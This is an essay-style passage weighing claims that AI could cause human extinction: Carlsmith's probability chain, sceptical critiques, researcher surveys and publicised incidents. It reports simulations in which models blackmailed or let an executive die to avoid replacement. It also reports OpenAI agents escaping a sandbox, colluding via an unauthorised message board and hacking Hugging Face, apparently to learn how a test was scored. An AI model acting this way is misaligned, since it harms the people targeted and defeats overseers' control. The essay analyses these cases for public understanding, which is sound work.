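Carl Sagan's campaign about nuclear winter is a useful test of this reasoning, because its publicity is well documented and scientists have had four decades to check the claim. Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University and the presenter of the television series *Cosmos*, and four colleagues argued that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and cause a deadly freeze. They wrote in their paper that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded".

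Critics say that Sagan publicised the nuclear winter theory before publishing it, and the dates support them. His article appeared in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, on 30 October 1983. The paper came out in *Science* nearly eight weeks later, on 23 December, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Between those dates, about 600 scientists and environmentalists attended a two-day conference in Washington, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*.

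They are also right about the public relations firm. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reports that the conference organisers hired Porter & Novelli that April and that the campaign cost $100,000. Reason is a libertarian magazine and the article is hostile to Sagan, but it draws on an interview the firm's chairman gave to a publication for science writers. Powell's master's thesis, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), adds that the firm promoted the conference, recruited artists to illustrate the theory, and set up a satellite link with Soviet scientists. The historian Joshua Howe, quoted by All Our Yesterdays, calls the conference "an extended, staged press release".

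It would be wrong, though, to say that no scientists had examined the work. Powell accuses Sagan's team of avoiding the normal channels of review, but also records that they held an informal review meeting in Cambridge in April and then submitted the paper to *Science*. Other scientists therefore saw the results before the public did. The wider scientific community had to wait for the published paper, by which time millions of people had read the conclusion. (Accounts of how many range from more than 10 million recipients of the magazine to 80 million readers.)

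Sagan also had a political aim, which was to cut the world's nuclear arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he stressed the theory's most extreme predictions in public. A cautious reader in 1983 who judged him only by his motives might have treated him as a publicity seeker and barely changed their mind.

But scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research had also found that soot and dust would probably cause freezing temperatures, according to the centre's *Aftermath of Nuclear War* (1983), a press sheet issued three days before the *Parade* article. They were taking part in the same conference as Sagan, so they weren't fully independent of him. The Pentagon was something like a reluctant witness, because it had a stronger reason to reject the theory. Yet in 1985 it acknowledged in its own study that nuclear war could cause a climatic catastrophe,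 while denying that this required any change in strategy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*.

### How the estimates changed

The first estimates of cooling after a nuclear war were too extreme. Sagan and his colleagues took as their main case a war with explosions equal to 5 billion tons of TNT. Scouras, Ice and Proper report in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) that the model put land temperatures at about −20°C after a month and below average for 300 days. But the model calculated changes only with height, treated smoke as covering the whole northern hemisphere evenly and at once, and left out the heat stored in the oceans.

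*Reason* magazine raised these objections in 1985, partly by quoting the physicist Edward Teller, who promoted missile defence and so had his own motive for doubting the theory. The general complaint turned out to be right. A later model that included the movement of air around the globe found that temperatures would fall by 10 to 20 degrees instead of 35, according to Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt*, a summary of a book about scientific controversies. Some people began to call this a "nuclear autumn", although the cooling would still have ruined crops.

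Researchers took up the subject again in the 2000s with better climate models. Scouras and colleagues describe a 2008 study which predicted that a large war would cause seven to eight degrees of cooling for years, with four degrees remaining after a decade. These averages cover a different area from the 1983 figures, so the two can't be compared exactly, but the newer study predicted milder cooling at first and a much longer cold period.

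Scientists still disagree about how much a smaller nuclear war would cool the climate. One group predicted that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cool the world by 1.1 degrees in the first year and up to 1.6 degrees later. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory used the same war scenario and climate model but found no nuclear winter. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the first group predicted. The first two teams disagree mainly about how much there is to burn in the cities and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm, which would carry smoke higher.

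Funding is a poor predictor of these results. Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear weapons for the US government but reached different conclusions. On the other side, Coefficient Giving has paid for research on the wider effects of nuclear war by two scientists who predict severe cooling. Political interests can still influence research in less obvious ways. Martin (1988) argued in *Nuclear winter* that they seemed to have affected how much attention scientists gave the subject, some of the assumptions in their models, and the criticisms of those models.

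Dismissing nuclear winter because of the public relations firm would have meant rejecting an effect that most later studies of a large war still find, although the figures in *Parade* overstated the freeze. The campaign was therefore a better reason to doubt the most dramatic number than to doubt that smoke could cool the planet. This is only one case, and a famous one. Paul Ehrlich, the other star of the 1983 conference, had become well known for predicting mass famines from overpopulation that did not arrive as he described.

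Claims about nuclear winter were easier to check than claims about the risk of extinction from AI. Although Scouras and colleagues consider the science unresolved, rival teams could rerun the calculation with their own assumptions about smoke, fuel and wind. Researchers have no agreed model of how a superintelligent machine would behave, so the public must rely on testimony for much more of the argument.

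## Do the publicised claims hold up against the evidence?

The argument that AI could cause human extinction rests on five claims that a reader can accept or deny one at a time: that companies will build highly capable systems, that some of these will pursue unintended goals, that those goals will conflict with human survival, that people will fail to correct the systems in time, and that developers will go ahead anyway. Nobody can check the argument by rerunning calculations, as scientists did for nuclear winter.

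Someone who rejects any one of these claims can reject the conclusion. They may think that present methods will hit a limit, that testing will expose bad goals before release, or that governments will step in after the first serious accident. Few people are certain about any of this, so the dispute is mostly about how likely each claim is.

### Putting numbers on the argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a widely discussed attempt to estimate those probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the movement's largest donor. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power. He estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the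 estimates.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
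| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer was about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent but did not give new figures for the separate premises.

Because the probabilities multiply, doubling one of them doubles the answer. Raising the third premise from 40 to 80 per cent gives 10 per cent, and lowering it to 10 gives 1.3 per cent. Disagreement about several premises compounds. A pessimist who gives all six 95 per cent gets 74 per cent, while an optimist who lowers only Carlsmith's third and fifth figures to 10 per cent gets 0.3 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures of his own, the answer ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He admitted that even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

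The 5 per cent estimate covers any permanent and unintended loss of human power by 2070. It is easy to misquote as the chance of extinction, but it includes outcomes in which people survive. It excludes disasters that people cause by misusing AI.

Splitting an argument into steps can bias the result as well. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so each added step tends to lower the overall probability. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting the argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, though he was by then used to thinking in six premises. He also pointed to a bias in the other direction, since the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues who were far more worried about it than most people.

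### Which premises have new evidence?

Events in 2025 and 2026 have mostly strengthened the first two premises. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks that would take a skilled worker at least two working days, an ability that would have seemed remote in 2021, and companies now sell systems that plan and act with little supervision. But being certain of both premises, with the other four unchanged, would raise the estimated probability of catastrophe only from 5 to 10 per cent. Fast progress in AI is therefore reason to take the argument more seriously, but it can't by itself make catastrophe likely.

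The third premise is harder to test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turned premises like Carlsmith's into narrower claims that experiments could address, such as whether systems will know if they are in training or in use. It found no public example at the time of an AI system seeking power against its makers' wishes. Since then, Anthropic has published simulations in which models resorted to blackmail, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company. Developers can't yet prevent all the behaviour they don't want, but the premise depends on whether that will still be true when systems are much more capable.

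No AI accident has caused anywhere near $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He expected smaller failures to come first, and thought they might lead to recalls, new laws and even international bans. The attack on Hugging Face produced such a response. Zvi lists a lawsuit against OpenAI, a subpoena from California's attorney general, and a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Carlsmith thought such corrections could still fail, for example if AI started to automate AI research, which would leave less time to learn from each accident, or if careful companies lost customers to careless ones.

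The evidence is mixed on whether developers will go ahead anyway. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack. In September, Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions presumably delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, but they were its own to make, and it has not given up building more capable systems.

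### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who responded to FLI's pause letter in 2023, object to putting a number on the risk of extinction by AI. People in the field call such an estimate a "P(doom)", and *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025) describes how asking for one became almost common even outside Silicon Valley. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor consider where such a number could come from. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no theory to calculate from. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which they think governments should not treat as a measurement.

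Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with an excellent record on other questions put it at 0.38 per cent. Both groups had months to exchange arguments, but their estimates hardly changed.

This is a good reason to ignore the difference between 5 and 10 per cent, but not to treat the risk as zero, because a confident claim of safety would need the same missing record or theory. Carlsmith defends his numbers only as a clearer way to disagree than phrases like "significant risk", and asks readers to hold them lightly, but readers don't see that request when a number appears in a headline. Narayanan and Kapoor advise preferring policies that would help whether the risk is high or low. Many advocates could accept this advice for everything short of a ban.

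### AI as a normal technology

Their second objection is to the premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because firms, laws and habits took that long to adapt. They argue that a system, however capable, has only as much power as people give it, and that people can limit that power with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. They think it implausible that a machine would take over the world to carry out a simple order, because a system with such poor judgement would fail at ordinary jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

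In Carlsmith's scheme, this means giving low probabilities to the third and fifth premises. The attack on Hugging Face can be read either way. OpenAI ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and anyone who thinks ordinary safeguards will do has to explain why such a familiar one failed at a leading company. But the harm was limited to a computer break-in, which the victim noticed and disclosed within days and which required no new theory of machine minds to explain. That is hard to reconcile with the view that ordinary safeguards are hopeless.

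A related argument is that humanity would have many chances to intervene. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Blake Richards and co-authors, one of whom worked at Google, makes this argument and calls extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". It argues that a superintelligent machine would at first need people to supply its electricity and chips, and so would have reason to keep them alive. The machine could do without them only in a fully automated economy, which people could decide not to build. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly advised people worried about an all-powerful malevolent computer not to build one.

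The philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, including Risto Uuk, who works for FLI, reply to this in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They agree about the checkpoints that come before superintelligence, and point out that FLI's pause letter was an attempt to use one. They have little faith in the later ones, because a superintelligence is by definition much better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion and planning, so it could make money on financial markets, deceive the public and obtain what it needs without permission.

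The reply is valid, but its conclusion follows mostly from the definition. If a machine can outwit everyone at everything, then nobody can stop it. A sceptic should instead ask how likely people are to build such a machine, and whether its weaker predecessors would reveal the problem first.

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, once asked whether, if an AI tried to wipe out humanity, people wouldn't notice and switch off the computers. The attack on Hugging Face is a small test of this. People noticed and intervened, but OpenAI didn't work out until a week after the attack ended that its own agents had probably been responsible. By 2023 Schmidt had come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

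Swoboda and colleagues also consider the view that the real danger is human error and malice, and that reducing these would make research on machine takeovers unnecessary. They agree that many risks come from human error and malice. But they argue that if every possible disaster counts as human error, advice to reduce it is useless until someone identifies which errors matter, and that may require studying takeovers. They add that experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so sharply that at least one side must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt that people will judge the risk well.

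### "The Weak Foundations of AI Doomsday"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who added up the movement's funding, has also attacked its arguments. "The Weak Foundations of AI Doomsday", an issue of her newsletter *AI PANIC*, publicises an academic review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). The review covers 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, drawn from a September 2024 search of two large scholarly databases.

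They found three recurring weaknesses. Many papers define dangerous AI by human qualities such as consciousness or free will, and assume that machines will acquire them. Many calculate dates and probabilities for events that nobody knows how to predict, which makes the writers look like experts on the future. Almost none discuss what AI depends on, such as chips, electricity, investment and politics. One exception is the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that machines could not keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate, because research gets harder and hardware reaches physical limits.

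These are fair criticisms of a lot of writing about AI risk, and the second applies to Carlsmith too. The other two mostly don't apply to him. His argument requires machines that plan, whether or not they are conscious, and does not depend on a sudden explosion of intelligence. He also discusses how a machine would have to obtain human labour, laboratories and time. Since his report was not a journal article, the review's method would have missed it, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that much of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals. A survey of weak papers can show that a field has low standards, but a conclusion should be judged by the best argument for it.

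The review's account of politics is less careful. According to the review, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. However, his firm is a main backer of Leading the Future, which fights state AI laws.

Some critics go further and say that no evidence could count against the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect. They have a stake in the answer, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they open by noting that their critics say it will destroy the world. The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest against the claim that a machine would behave perfectly until it could win, since good behaviour would then not count as evidence against the claim. It is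 weaker against Carlsmith, who chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers would live to see whether he was right.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), another sceptical paper, sorts AI risks by how much evidence there is for them. The first level contains risks that people can already observe, such as effects on labour. The paper also compares the extinction argument with the record of 2023 to 2025. Such comparisons need regular updating, because new events can change the record. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came seven months after the paper.

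Most people hear about a survey, an experiment, an incident or an insider's warning, and never see the argument set out as a list of premises. The four examples below are among the most famous. They can't show how often publicised claims are exaggerated, because a claim may have become famous through exaggeration.

### Do half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction?

In 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology toured the United States with a presentation called *The AI Dilemma*. They told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. The claim spread widely, and sceptics repeated it too. Age of Transformation's *AI doomers are wrong* reported that "more than half" of researchers held this view.

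The claim comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which Katja Grace co-founded. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17 per cent, replied. Only about 160 answered the question behind the claim, which was what probability they put on human inability to control advanced AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent.

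The "half" and the "10 per cent" were accurate for that question, but Harris and Raskin left out the second part of the outcome, which could include a future in which everyone is alive but no longer in charge. They also presented the answers of about 160 people as the view of "AI researchers" in general. Weiss-Blatt (2023), in *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business*, accused them of "freaking people out with dubious survey stats". AI Impacts had published its wording and response rate, so the presenters were responsible for the omissions, which journalists then repeated.

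The low response rate matters if worried researchers were more willing to reply. If 30 per cent of all researchers saw a 10 per cent risk and were twice as likely to answer as the others, they would make up 46 per cent of the replies. The published results are not enough to tell whether this happened.

The answers were also inconsistent. In the same survey, the median estimate for AI causing extinction or disempowerment by any route was only 5 per cent, lower than the median for its doing so through loss of control, even though the broader outcome can't be less likely. AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, and found that between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The larger sample suggests that the original claim roughly matches the estimates researchers give when asked, but it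 doesn't make those estimates reliable. The same respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but not to be able to automate every occupation until 2116.

Critics can now cite a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* that only 3.4 per cent of 3,718 answers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

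That answer goes beyond the question. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in fifty years may still worry most about fake videos in next year's election. No single worry attracted more than 11 per cent of answers, so a small share does not show that researchers are unconcerned about a risk. Another 4 per cent named the alignment and control of AI, which Karanam counted separately. She coded most of the answers herself, and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement. Both surveys can be right, because many researchers think extinction is possible but few name it as their main worry.

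### Do AI models blackmail people?

In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety report with a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails saying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In 84 per cent of runs, it threatened to expose the affair, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values. TechCrunch wrote in its headline that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline".

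The headline omitted that the engineer, the affair and the company were fictional, though the article explained this. It also suggested that the model regularly resorted to blackmail. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement, and reported that it usually tried milder methods, such as pleading by email, when it could.

In a larger study in June, Anthropic ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Instructions not to harm people or exploit private information reduced the blackmail but did not stop it. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. In an even more artificial scenario, many models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die in an overheated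 server room. Drew Spartz based his video title about murder on this result.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is the best-known critique. It compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", but later study of another chimpanzee, Nim, suggested that he was largely copying his trainers. The paper argues that some AI researchers are repeating the same mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, often omitting proper comparison conditions, and using words such as "wants" and "schemes" without first showing that they apply. It adds that many of these researchers belong to a small community that expects to find dangerous behaviour.

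Anthropic's June study avoids the first mistake, since it reports rates over many runs. It also compared different conditions, and blackmail almost disappeared when the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict with the company's goals. The criticism of language is harder to answer. A model trained on human writing may be continuing a familiar plot, in which a guilty secret comes to light just as the hero is about to lose his job. One result fits this explanation poorly. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. Even if the model is imitating stories, its blackmail would still be a problem for the person targeted.

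In this case the company disclosed the main limitations, but headline writers and video makers left them out, and the company still benefited from the publicity. The accurate claim is that models from several companies will choose blackmail in an artificial situation designed to elicit it, and that their makers could not reliably prevent it with instructions.

### Did "rogue AI" attack Hugging Face?

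Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that its systems had been attacked from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, describes the agents as "escaping their sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain them). She calls the incident a tangible example of how AI can "go rogue" and do what would be a crime if a person did it.

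METR published the results of its investigation on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

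Much of the "rogue" story is therefore accurate. The agents escaped an environment designed to contain them, cooperated in large numbers without permission, and broke into a real company that had no part in the test. Short accounts usually leave out that OpenAI had assigned the agents hacking tasks, and that they were apparently trying to do well in the test. METR did not report that the agents were trying to survive, gain lasting power or harm anyone, though readers who know "rogue AI" from films or the academic literature will probably imagine a machine with its own plans for the world.

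That motive is less reassuring than it sounds. In the extinction argument, a machine can be dangerous without hating people if it has a goal its makers did not quite intend and a reason to take whatever access would help it reach that goal. An agent that attacks a company to learn how a test will be marked fits this pattern on a small scale. But the incident is little evidence for the further premise that such behaviour will grow until humanity loses control.

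METR's account of the agents' motives also needs some caution. Investigators had to infer those motives from what the agents did and wrote, and a model's written reasoning does not always match what produces its behaviour. METR studies such dangers, and OpenAI had invited it in, so it had reasons both to find the incident alarming and to stay on good terms with the company.

The word "rogue" leaves out the test, but people who wanted to play the attack down also left out facts. Zvi quotes an observer who said that senators at the hearing on rogue AI rejected the idea that these were "mere industrial incidents" caused by simple human mistakes. Human mistakes certainly contributed, since OpenAI's isolation failed, but the phrase "industrial incident" leaves out the 70,000 messages.

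### Do the people building AI believe it could kill everyone?

In his most quoted sentence, Jacob Coxon said that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is a claim about opinion inside the laboratories, and Evan Hubinger and other colleagues confirmed that some people at Anthropic hold this belief. Forlini adds that Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher at OpenAI, raised concerns about humanity's future in a blog post that week.

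Hubinger called Coxon "correct", but his own estimate of more than 10 per cent covered the next decade, which runs to 2036. Coxon's "end of the decade" presumably means 2030. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely after 2030 than before, because systems will be more capable by then, could agree with Hubinger and still find Coxon's date much too early.

Coxon also didn't say how many people he meant. "The people building AI" sounds like most or all of them, and "could" would cover someone who sees a chance of one in a thousand. No one has published a survey of a random sample of staff at the leading laboratories. The Pacing the Frontier letter is no substitute, because people can want tools to control the pace of AI without expecting to die. Palisade Research's interviews don't settle it either, because they were mostly with former employees, who are probably more worried than those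 who stay. In the University College London survey, the share naming existential risk as their main worry was about the same in industry as in universities. This suggests that people in industry generally are not unusually preoccupied with it, though most of them don't work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some journalists complained that Coxon had offered no proof. The technology reporter Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he had revealed no specific wrongdoing. Forlini wanted documents, names and examples. A survey would have supported his statement about what colleagues believe better than documents. The complaint is fairer for the other half of his post, where he said neither company was acting responsibly. He could have described a decision he thought reckless without giving away technical secrets, and the public could then have asked the companies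 to defend it.

The headline on Forlini's article changed the claim further. It says that a former researcher "claims AI could kill us all by 2030", which turns Coxon's report of what other people believe into his own prediction. He does think the danger is real, so the headline isn't unfair to him. But the prediction can't be checked until 2030, while the original statement could be checked now by asking laboratory staff what they believe.
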